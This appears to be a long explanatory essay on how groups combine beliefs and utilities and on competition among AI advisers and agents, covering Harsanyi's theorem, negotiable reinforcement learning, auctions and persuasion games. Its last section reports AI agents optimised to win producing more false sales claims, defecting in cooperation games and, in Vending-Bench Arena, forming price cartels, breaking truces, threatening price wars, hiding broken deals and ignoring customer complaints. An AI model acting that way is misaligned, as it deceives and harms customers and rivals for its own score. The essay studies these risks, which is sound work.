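| Lowest payoff, sound or faulty batch | −200 | −30 | 0 |
| Largest regret, sound or faulty batch | 200 | 30 | 100 |

Three of the four calculations favour inspecting. The exception is maximin applied to the batch's condition, which would reject the batch even if both agents put the chance of a fault at one in a million.

Applying maximin to the estimates avoids that absurdity, but it gives the most pessimistic agent too much influence. If B claimed that a fault was more than 70% likely, the group would reject the batch, whatever A said. With simple averaging, B could raise the group's estimate to 55% at most, which is too low for the group to reject the batch.

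Minimax regret has a different flaw. Adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the supplier also offers a larger order that pays 180 if the batch is sound and −420 if it is faulty. On A's estimate this order is worth 120, which raises the regret of inspecting to 60. The largest regret of accepting the original batch is still 50, and that of the larger order is 90. The group would now accept the original batch without inspecting it, although neither the batch nor the inspection has changed.

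### Harsanyi's theorem

When the parties' interests differ too, the group also needs a way to combine their utilities. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives the classic answer. If every individual and the group maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

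The indifference condition makes the group's utility depend only on the members' utilities. A fair coin toss between two options gives each member the average of its utilities for those options, and it must do the same for the group. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant works for all such lotteries. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the parties still have to negotiate them. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) notes that Sen and others have objected to Harsanyi's use of the result to argue for utilitarianism.

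The proof also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example in which they don't. Two gentlemen may fight a duel or call it off. Each values winning at 1, losing (and dying) at −5, and calling it off at 0. If each is 85% sure of winning, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel, so both want to fight. But whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4. A group that gives them equal weight must therefore oppose the duel whatever probabilities it uses, even though both men favour it.

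Unequal weights help only if one gentleman counts at least five times as much as the other. More generally, according to *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), a group that maximises expected utility and always follows unanimous strict preferences must, under some technical conditions, adopt the probabilities or the utilities of a single member. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar impossibility for groups whose preferences allow for vaguer beliefs.

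### Giving more weight to the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, avoids the impossibility by not requiring the group to have a single set of beliefs. Two parties jointly own a machine and choose its policy, a plan for what to do after every possible observation. The policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch proved that after each observation such a policy maximises

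*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights that the parties agreed on at the start, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities they gave to what the machine has observed so far, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the utilities they now expect. The machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and gives more weight to the party that predicted its observations better. If the parties start with equal weights, and the first gave an observation a probability of 80% while the second gave it 40%, their weights become 2 to 1 in favor of the first.

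The weights shift because each party cares most about what the machine does in situations that party considers likely. Beforehand, the first party considers the observation twice as likely as the second does, so a promise of favourable treatment if it occurs is worth relatively more to the first party. The second party can agree to this in exchange for better treatment in other cases. If both parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, which gives Harsanyi's formula.

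*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No policy that gives fixed weights to their utilities can give both of them 27.

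A few observations could shift most of the control in the purchase. Suppose the firms jointly own a buying agent and start with equal weights, and for every batch firm A predicts a 10% fault rate and firm B predicts 40%. Each sound batch multiplies firm A's weight relative to firm B's by 90/60, or 1.5, and each faulty batch divides it by 4. If nine of the first ten batches are sound, firm A then has nearly ten times firm B's weight.

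The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. With a common prior, they would then agree, so the weights matter only when disagreement persists. Critch suggests that Alice might offer Bob some control over the machine in exchange for evidence that he has seen and she has not.

### When the loser wants to leave

The parties are in effect betting on what the machine will observe, and the loser may later want to back out. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested this in a simulated grid world. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of failing.

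When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned towards goal 1. The second party's expected reward then fell sharply. In the world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had given failure a probability of zero, so that party immediately lost all its weight, and no later observation could restore it.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a party that loses this way may be tempted to end the cooperation, though the simulated parties had no way to do so. A contract with penalties could hold the parties to the deal. They could also limit how far the weights can shift, which would reduce their expected gain but give the loser less reason to abandon the policy.

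Critch also warns that the parties may misreport their beliefs. Suppose Alice is 85% sure that the cake will be red, Bob puts the chance at 45%, and they start with equal weights. If both are honest, the robot splits a red cake and gives Bob a green one, so Alice expects 17. If she claims to be 95% sure, her weight for a red cake rises to more than twice Bob's, and the robot gives her all of it. Her expectation, by her true beliefs, rises from 17 to 25.5, while Bob's falls from 25.5 to 16.5.

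Pareto optimality does not guarantee that both parties gain from joint ownership, since a policy that serves only Alice can be Pareto-optimal. For both to gain, the initial weights must leave each party better off than it would be without a deal.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

A more basic objection is that unanimous support may not justify the policy. Mongin calls it "spurious unanimity" when people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. In one example, everyone in a small country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want and expect it to sweep away their traditional way of life. Others want to preserve that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

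*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that separates bets based purely on differing beliefs from ordinary trade. A deal passes if everyone affected prefers it and would all still prefer it under some single shared belief. If an inventor is 90% sure that a start-up will succeed and an investor thinks the chance is 30%, they may still agree to share the risk and the profits. This deal passes because both would still want it if they shared either estimate.

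The duel fails the test because each gentleman needs a chance of winning above 5/6, and they can't both have one. The bet on the cake also fails, because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. Each expects to gain 7, but their combined utility falls from 40 to 30 whatever the colour. The original purchase passes if firm B pays for the whole inspection, because both firms would then still gain if they agreed on a probability of 40%.

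One weakness of the test is that it allows beliefs nobody holds. As the 2013 paper acknowledges, adding a remote scenario in which a bet makes everyone rich can make the bet pass, even if everyone considers that scenario impossible. A stricter test would consider only beliefs that lie between those of the parties.

Critch and Russell have a practical reason to accept deals that fail these tests. They worry that two countries unable to agree on a joint AI system will race to build rival ones. Each country will judge a proposed policy by its own beliefs, so it is more likely to consent to a policy that uses those beliefs. This is a reason to offer the parties a bet if they would otherwise compete destructively, but it does not show that the bet improves on a joint policy they would have accepted without it.

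### Averaging beliefs and utilities

The 2004 paper by Gilboa and colleagues instead requires the group to follow its members' unanimous indifference only between options whose probabilities they all agree on. The group's utilities and probabilities must then both be weighted averages of its members' own. With equal weights, the group gives each gentleman a 50% chance of winning and rejects the duel. In the purchase, it uses the 25% estimate and inspects the batch.

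Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that when a group uses linear pooling, the order of averaging and updating can reverse its decision. In a version of the duel example, the group learns that one gentleman does not have a superior weapon. If the group averages the gentlemen's beliefs first and then updates on the news, it values the duel at 0.08 and favours it. If the gentlemen update first, the group values it at −0.19 and opposes it.

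Logarithmic pooling avoids this problem. Dietrich proves that combining it with a weighted sum of utilities is the only way for a group to both maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. The proof assumes that the group's preferences change continuously with its members' preferences, and that they follow the members' unanimous preferences when the members share all their beliefs. In the purchase, logarithmic pooling gives a 21% chance of a fault, so the firms would still inspect.

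People can agree on a probability that their combined information shows to be wrong. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own, and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white. Someone who draws a white ball thinks there is only a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, since the other person would also have to draw one. If both report 10%, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. Averaging their estimates would still give 10%. If the two people tell each other their estimates, they can make the same inference and correct them.

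## When competition serves the people choosing

People making a decision often don't need to settle a disagreement with one agent, because they can turn to its rivals. A seller can invite more bidders instead of haggling with one buyer, and a user who distrusts one adviser can consult another. Agents that aren't trying to be helpful may then offer better terms or more honest advice to avoid losing out to a rival.

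### An extra bidder or more bargaining power

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, asked whether an auction or a negotiation is worth more to a seller. Suppose an object is worth nothing to the seller, and a buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With only this buyer, the seller does best by naming a price and refusing to haggle. At a price of *p*, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − *p*, so the seller's expected revenue is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the price is 1/2.

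Now suppose a second buyer appears, but the seller loses all bargaining power. It must hold an auction with no reserve (minimum price), in which the price rises until one buyer drops out. The final price is the lower of the two buyers' values, which averages 1/3.

| | Seller's expected revenue | Buyers' expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, best take-it-or-leave-it price | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
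| Two buyers, auction without a reserve | 1/3 | 1/3 (1/6 each) | 2/3 |

The reasoning works for any number of buyers. Bulow and Klemperer call 2*v* − 1 the marginal revenue of a buyer whose value is *v*. On average, the seller earns the marginal revenue of whoever gets the object. For example, if the bidding stops at 0.6, the winner's value averages 0.8, and 2 × 0.8 − 1 is 0.6. With one buyer and the best price, the seller earns 2*v* − 1 when that is positive and zero when there is no sale. In the auction, the second buyer's marginal revenue replaces this zero. It also averages zero, but it varies, and the seller gains from the variation because the object always goes to the buyer with the higher marginal revenue. An auction with one extra bidder therefore earns the seller more than any negotiation without that bidder.

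The proof assumes that the bidders are alike, care only about their average gain and have independent information. Marginal revenue must rise with a buyer's value, and every bidder must value the object at least as much as the seller does. The last assumption matters because, if the second buyer has less than a 75% chance of being seriously interested, the seller in the example does better with one buyer and a fixed price.

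The result also measures only the seller's revenue. Each buyer in the example gains from the auction too, but only because the alternative is a seller that dictates the price. A lone buyer that could dictate a price of zero would expect to gain 1/2. Bulow and Klemperer note that when a buyer invites the bids, competitive bidding gives lower average prices than negotiating with fewer suppliers. The two firms buying components might therefore save more by finding another supplier than by training a better negotiator, at least if price is all that matters. In a complex contract, an auction on price alone would miss the trades across several issues that create value.

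In *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, Klemperer (2002) reported that many real auctions had worked very badly, including some that leading economists had helped to design.

### Advisers with opposite biases

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for competition between AI advisers. Each provider wants to steer the user's decision for its own ends, and none shares the user's goals. The user may still do well if some combination of the providers' utilities with non-negative weights, plus a constant, is within a small error ε of the user's utility for every action and situation. In geometric terms, the user's utility must lie close to the convex hull of the providers' utilities, the set of all their weighted averages.

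Their example is a doctor who consults medical models that each favour one company's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, X and Y. The right drug for the patient is worth 10 points to the doctor and the wrong one 4. Each model scores the outcome as the doctor does, but adds 8 points if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Model X | Model Y | Average of the models |
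|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 10 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| X | Y | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Y | X | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Y | Y | 10 | 10 | 18 | 14 |

Each model scores its own drug highest for every patient. But every prescription gives exactly one model a bonus, so the average of the models' scores is always the doctor's score plus 4, and it ranks the drugs as the doctor does.

Suppose 60% of patients need drug X, and the doctor cannot tell which ones. If model X is the only adviser, its best policy is to recommend drug X to everyone. The doctor then averages 7.6 points, the same as with no adviser. If model Y is available but equally uninformative, the doctor still prescribes drug X every time, and model Y also averages 7.6. Model Y can raise its own average to 13.2 and the doctor's to 10 by telling the truth about every patient, which leaves model X worse off, but model X cannot prevent it.

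The general proof uses the same idea. If the user were doing badly in an equilibrium, honest advice from any provider would raise the user's utility, and with it the weighted average of the providers' utilities. At least one provider would then gain by becoming honest, so this could not have been an equilibrium. The proof holds even if nobody knows the weights.

A lone adviser faces no competitive pressure. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a user who guesses the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions and an adviser that wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are independent, the adviser's best policy leaves the user no more accurate than without advice. If the answers are related, that policy can raise the number of correct guesses by at most 50%.

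Having several advisers is also not enough if they ignore each other. In another example from Collina and colleagues, a judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and gains 2 from a correct verdict and 1 from a wrong one. The prosecutor benefits only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, though each prefers them to be correct. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer presents evidence that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, the largest share for which the judge would still acquit. The judge then gains 5/3 on average, the same as from convicting everyone without hearing any evidence, while knowing the truth would give 2. A prosecutor that anticipated the defence lawyer's strategy would reveal the truth, because this would double its own payoff.

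### Three versions of the guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three results, which differ in how the user consults the advisers. Utilities run from 0 to 1.

| What the user does | Further assumption | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the advisers and makes the best possible use of their answers | A perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action | At most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser |
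| Consults them all, honestly reports current beliefs, and usually but not always picks the action that looks best | The user's and advisers' information are substitutes | At most 2ε below the best possible result, minus further losses from imperfect choices and unfinished conversations |
| Tries them all, then uses only the one that gives the best results on average | None about the information | At most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser |

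The version with imperfect choices sounds the most realistic, but its further losses are large. Even with two possible actions and no alignment error, guaranteeing a result within 0.3 of the best requires more than 10²² rounds of conversation. Real conversations might do far better than the formula guarantees.

The result is simpler and stronger when the user picks one adviser after a trial. Any provider can win the user by offering the policy a perfectly aligned adviser would use, and all the providers know this. They compete even though they care about the user's decisions and not about being chosen. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion from a different assumption in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*. In their model, the user receives the whole benefit of the advisers' information whenever the advisers are even slightly uncertain about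 each other's preferences.

### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a combination of biased models can match a user's goals. They had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 ethical scenarios with a prompt describing an ordinary person, and used these scores as a stand-in for the user's values. The advisers were the same model with 100 rewordings of the prompt. The best weighted combination of advisers had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. For films, where the target was human viewers' average rating, the reduction was about 75%.

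A plain average did worse than the best single adviser on the films, so the weights matter. The researchers found similar results with more varied advisers, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films. In a test on opinion polls, they treated individual respondents as users and nine language models as advisers. The best combination again beat the best single model.

These tests support the idea that a mixture can be closer to a person than any of its parts, but they are weak evidence for the guarantee. The theorems require a close match on every outcome that matters, whereas the tests measured average error. The ethics test was also easy, because the same model played the user and all the advisers.

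A separate set of simulations computed the equilibria of small games with up to six providers, in which the user picks one adviser. The user's utility never fell below the predicted minimum and was often well above it. Going from one provider to two usually brought a significant improvement. The providers were tables of numbers whose best strategies a program could calculate, so the simulations check the mathematics and do not show how companies or language models would behave.

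### Biases that do not cancel

The drug example works only because the doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs. If some patients need only rest, the average of the two models adds 4 points to either drug and nothing to rest, so the average no longer matches the doctor's goals. Competition might still help, because the convex-hull condition is sufficient but not necessary.

A bias that all providers share is worse. Suppose two models have no favourite brand, but both add 4 points for prescribing any drug. For a patient who needs rest, the doctor gets 10 points from prescribing rest and 8 from an unnecessary drug, while each model gets 10 from rest and 12 from the drug. If most patients do need a drug, both models can recommend one to everybody, and neither gains by exposing the other. Adding more models with the same bias would not change this.

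Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also arise by chance, if every developer aims for the user's goals and misses in a random direction. By their formula, 415 independent models would keep ε below 0.1 with 95% probability if there are ten actions and ten situations, but the user could still lose 0.2. No market has that many independent developers, and the correlated errors described earlier suggest that real models often miss in the same direction.

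**Collusion.** With equal bonuses, the two drug companies have nothing to gain from a secret deal. If a patient who needs drug Y gets drug X, model X gains 2 points and model Y loses 14, so no payment could satisfy both. If model X's bonus is 20 and model Y's is 4, weights of 1/6 and 5/6 still make the biases cancel, so the guarantee holds if the companies compete. But model X now gains 14 points from the wrong prescription, and model Y loses only 10. If points can be exchanged for money, company X can pay company Y to keep quiet, and both gain at the patient's expense.

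A doctor who sees which patients recover can compare AI models over time, but someone seeking advice on a career or an election gets little such feedback and may choose the most convincing adviser. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans who had strong incentives to succeed. According to the paper, campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals with stronger cases.

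The theorems assume that each provider commits to a policy before users choose. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that a model's weights are expensive to train and stay fixed after release. They concede that it will fit less well as agents retain more memory and change over time. A provider that can alter its model after a trial could give honest advice during the trial and stop once the user signs a contract.

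Providers must also reach an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof that, with several advisers, even computing one adviser's best response can be infeasible.

### One model for many users

People want different things from the same models, so Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extended the theory from one user to many. If each provider can offer every user a separate policy, a similar condition guarantees each user nearly the benefit of an aligned adviser that knows what all the providers know. The providers in effect compete for each user separately, and new users do not weaken the guarantee for existing ones.

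If each provider must offer everyone the same model, as with open-weight models, some equilibria leave all users with almost no useful information. A provider might gain from one user knowing a fact but lose more if another user acts on it. Since it cannot tell only one of them, it withholds the fact from both.

A stricter condition and further assumptions restore the guarantee. The stricter condition requires some providers' goals to be combinations of the users' goals, whereas the original requires each user's goals to be a combination of the providers' goals. In tests on opinion polls, with demographic groups as users, errors were about 40% larger for the stricter condition than for the original, and some groups were harder to serve than others under the original condition.

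### When rivals reveal what they know

The convex-hull condition fails if the drug companies care only about sales, because every sale for one is a lost sale for the other and the average of their utilities is the same whatever the patient needs. Competition can still lead them to reveal the truth. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study persuaders with exactly opposed interests who commission independent studies and must let the audience see the results. Any persuader can reveal everything, so none can end up with less than it would get from full disclosure, and because their gains and losses cancel, none can end up with more. If some uncertainty remained, at least one could usually design a study to exploit it, so in most cases every equilibrium reveals all that the audience needs for the best decision. The result can fail if the persuaders have only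 a few kinds of study to choose from, and competition may then reduce the information the audience gets.

Competition works less well when each persuader knows only about its own product. Suppose two sellers each have a 50% chance of having a good product, and a buyer picks whichever seems better, as long as it is more likely good than bad. If both sellers are honest, each makes a sale 37.5% of the time. If seller A always praises a good product and praises a bad one 98% of the time, while seller B stays honest, the buyer still buys from A when A praises its product and B admits its own is bad. A's chance of a sale rises to almost 50%, and B cannot expose the exaggeration because it doesn't know A's quality.

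More rivals can reduce this problem, and so can a buyer who commits in advance to a decision rule. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, found that each seller discloses more as the number of sellers grows, but that disclosure becomes complete only as that number approaches infinity. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, proved that a buyer who commits to a suitable rule can always make honesty an equilibrium without giving up any of the possible benefit. One such rule is never to buy from a seller whose policy allows any exaggeration, even when the product is probably good.

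The effect of adding persuaders also depends on how they take part. In *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (2018), Li and Norman constructed cases in which adding a persuader reduces the information revealed. This can happen when persuaders speak in turn, choose their strategies at random or cannot freely coordinate their evidence with others'. In *Sequential persuasion* (2021), they showed that speaking in turn never produces a more informative equilibrium than speaking at the same time. By contrast, in *Collective Sampling* (2023), Zhou considers a process in which information keeps coming out until every persuader agrees to stop. In that process, adding persuaders or making their interests less similar leads to more disclosure.

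People in a laboratory experiment disclosed less than theory predicts. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, asked a receiver to guess the colour of a ball drawn from three red and seven blue. One persuader earned money if the guess was red. In one of the two treatments, a second persuader responded to the first and earned money if the guess was blue. Each could choose a perfect detector, a detector biased towards the colour that paid them, or none at all. In theory, the first persuader should choose the biased detector when alone, which would let the receiver guess correctly 86% of the time. When facing a rival, the first persuader should choose the perfect one.

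Adding a second persuader increased the information revealed and the receiver's earnings, but disclosure remained well short of full. Most of the improvement came from the second persuader's evidence rather than from greater honesty by the first, who still chose the biased detector more often than any other. On average, the biased detector earned the first persuader as much as the perfect one, because the second persuader did not always counter it and the receiver did not always draw the right conclusion.

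## What happens when agents are optimised to win

Competition serves users when the best way to win is to serve them. But agents that developers train or instruct to win may find other ways to win. They can exploit whoever picks the winner, fail to cooperate when they would all gain, or cooperate with one another at the expense of outsiders such as customers.

### Learning to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social-media posts about news stories. A model wrote two messages for each product, politician or story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, then chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to write messages like the one the majority chose. In a variant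 called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

In tests on new products, politicians and stories, the audience preferred the trained models' messages to the untrained models' between 50% and 58% of the time. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content, and the table shows how often it found any before and after training with text feedback.

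| Harmful content | Qwen | Relative change | Llama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | +40% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +14% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | +12% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +8% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | +27% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +26% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | +16% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +40% |
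| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | +189% | 7.8% → 5.5% | −29% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in social-media disinformation, is a rise of about three percentage points in one model. Disinformation fell in the other model, although its posts also became more popular. Some of the rates are based on very few messages. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's false pitches rose from about nine to about 13.

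The abstract also pairs results from different models and training methods. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama trained with the basic method, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The 4.9% gain in vote share is also Llama's, while the increases in disinformation and populism reported with it were measured in Qwen. The 6.3% figure means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch over the competing one 56.3% of the time, not that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

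Detected deception can explain very little of the gain in sales. With text feedback, Llama won 5.9 points more often than an even match, while its share of false pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if every extra false pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 points of the gain. The rest must come from harmless changes or from tricks that GPT-4o missed. With the basic method, Qwen's false pitches became more common (1.4%) with almost no gain in sales. A company might therefore be able to remove false pitches from the training data and still keep most of the benefit, though El and Zou did not test this.

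The trained Llama was also more persuasive to people. In 520 of 925 comparisons, human participants said its pitch would make them more likely to buy than the untrained model's.

It is less clear whether competition caused the harm. The two messages in each training comparison came from the same model, so the model was not competing against a rival. A monopolist training its model on customers' preferences would use the same procedure. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages or on ratings of single messages. Competition, the pursuit of approval and the extra training may all have contributed.

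The right remedy depends on the cause. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not have caught this, and fewer sellers would not have helped them. A rival able to expose the made-up claim might have helped, just as a critic kept the judge reliable for longer in the debate training by Kenton and colleagues. The instructions told the models to stay truthful, but the training rewarded them only for being chosen.

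### Why optimisation can end cooperation

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests models in a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200 points. But a contribution of 100 returns only 50 to the contributor, so a player who keeps their points while the others contribute ends with 250.

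GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, compared with 20% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The two models differ in more than reasoning, but prompting GPT-4o to reason through five or six steps roughly halved its contributions.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had the players meet repeatedly and let them choose whether to join an institution whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Several conventional models sustained high levels of cooperation, while reasoning models of the o1 series struggled to cooperate. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in 2026 also consistently defected in one-off games.

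None of these researchers trained the models to win such games. But when a game is played only once, keeping the points is the correct answer for a player whose only goal is to maximise its own score. A model that gets better at finding correct answers will cooperate less, unless its goal also includes the other players' scores.

Learning by trial and error has the same effect. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Defecting earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does.

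An agent that learns independently treats the other agent's behaviour as part of its surroundings and shifts towards whatever pays more. Suppose the one-point advantage of not cooperating leads each agent to divide its odds of cooperating by 1.1 after every round. Two agents that start by cooperating 90% of the time will cooperate only 10% of the time after about 46 rounds. Their average payoff falls from 1.9 to 1.1 because each agent's learning ignores the loss it causes the other.

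This calculation assumes that agents can't react to earlier rounds. If they can, an agent that defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, and the agents may learn to cooperate. Sellers can cooperate by keeping prices high.

### Collusion by pricing and bidding programs

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program received the previous round's prices but could not communicate with its rivals, and nobody had programmed it to collude. The programs learned to charge more than they would have under competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its own price too, and the two then gradually returned to the high price. This response makes undercutting unprofitable, but the programs needed hundreds of thousands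 of rounds to learn it, which few real markets would allow.

Language models can set high prices without this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, and the agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the instructions affected these prices. Agents told to put long-run profit first charged more than agents also reminded that lower prices usually increase sales.

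Learning programs can collude as buyers too. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that the programs settled on low bids in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Telling the programs the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive.

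Collusion of this kind undermines Bulow and Klemperer's argument for inviting an extra bidder. If two bidders agree that one of them will drop out immediately, an auction without a reserve earns nothing, and the seller would have earned more by offering a single buyer a fixed price.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues studied language-model sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both post prices. The sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages than when they could not.

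### Cartels among vending machines

*Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. It is told that only its final bank balance counts. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

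| Round in 2026 | Competitors | Collusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models | Opus 4.8 lost to both |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 joined some, GPT-5.5 refused | Fable 5 came last |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games | GPT-5.6 Sol won |
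| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None | GPT-6 Sol won three of four games |

In one case from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival's proposal was collusion that someone might report. It concluded that the simulation allowed it, accepted the proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed prices. When it did refuse to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

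In one run described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 first called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share that were attempts to coordinate was more than twice as high.

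The best-known cartel lasted less than a day. In the July round, all three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but chose not to report it, because it considered undercutting to be competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report. Management sent the same noncommittal reply to every message and never intervened.

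Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechFeed reports that after Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3, it kept quiet about it for a week while both rivals undercut Kimi. Opus 5 also offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Opus 5 also treated customers poorly. It paid $8.54 in refunds over six arena games, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring complaints would save money and carried no clear penalty.

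Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a vending machine alone. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both present that figure as its score against rivals, but it can't have come from breaking truces or forming cartels. Results can differ considerably between solo runs and the arena, where models compete. In September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in the arena. Grok 4.7 beat Opus 5.5 by $1,302 when each ran alone, but finished $164 behind it in the arena.

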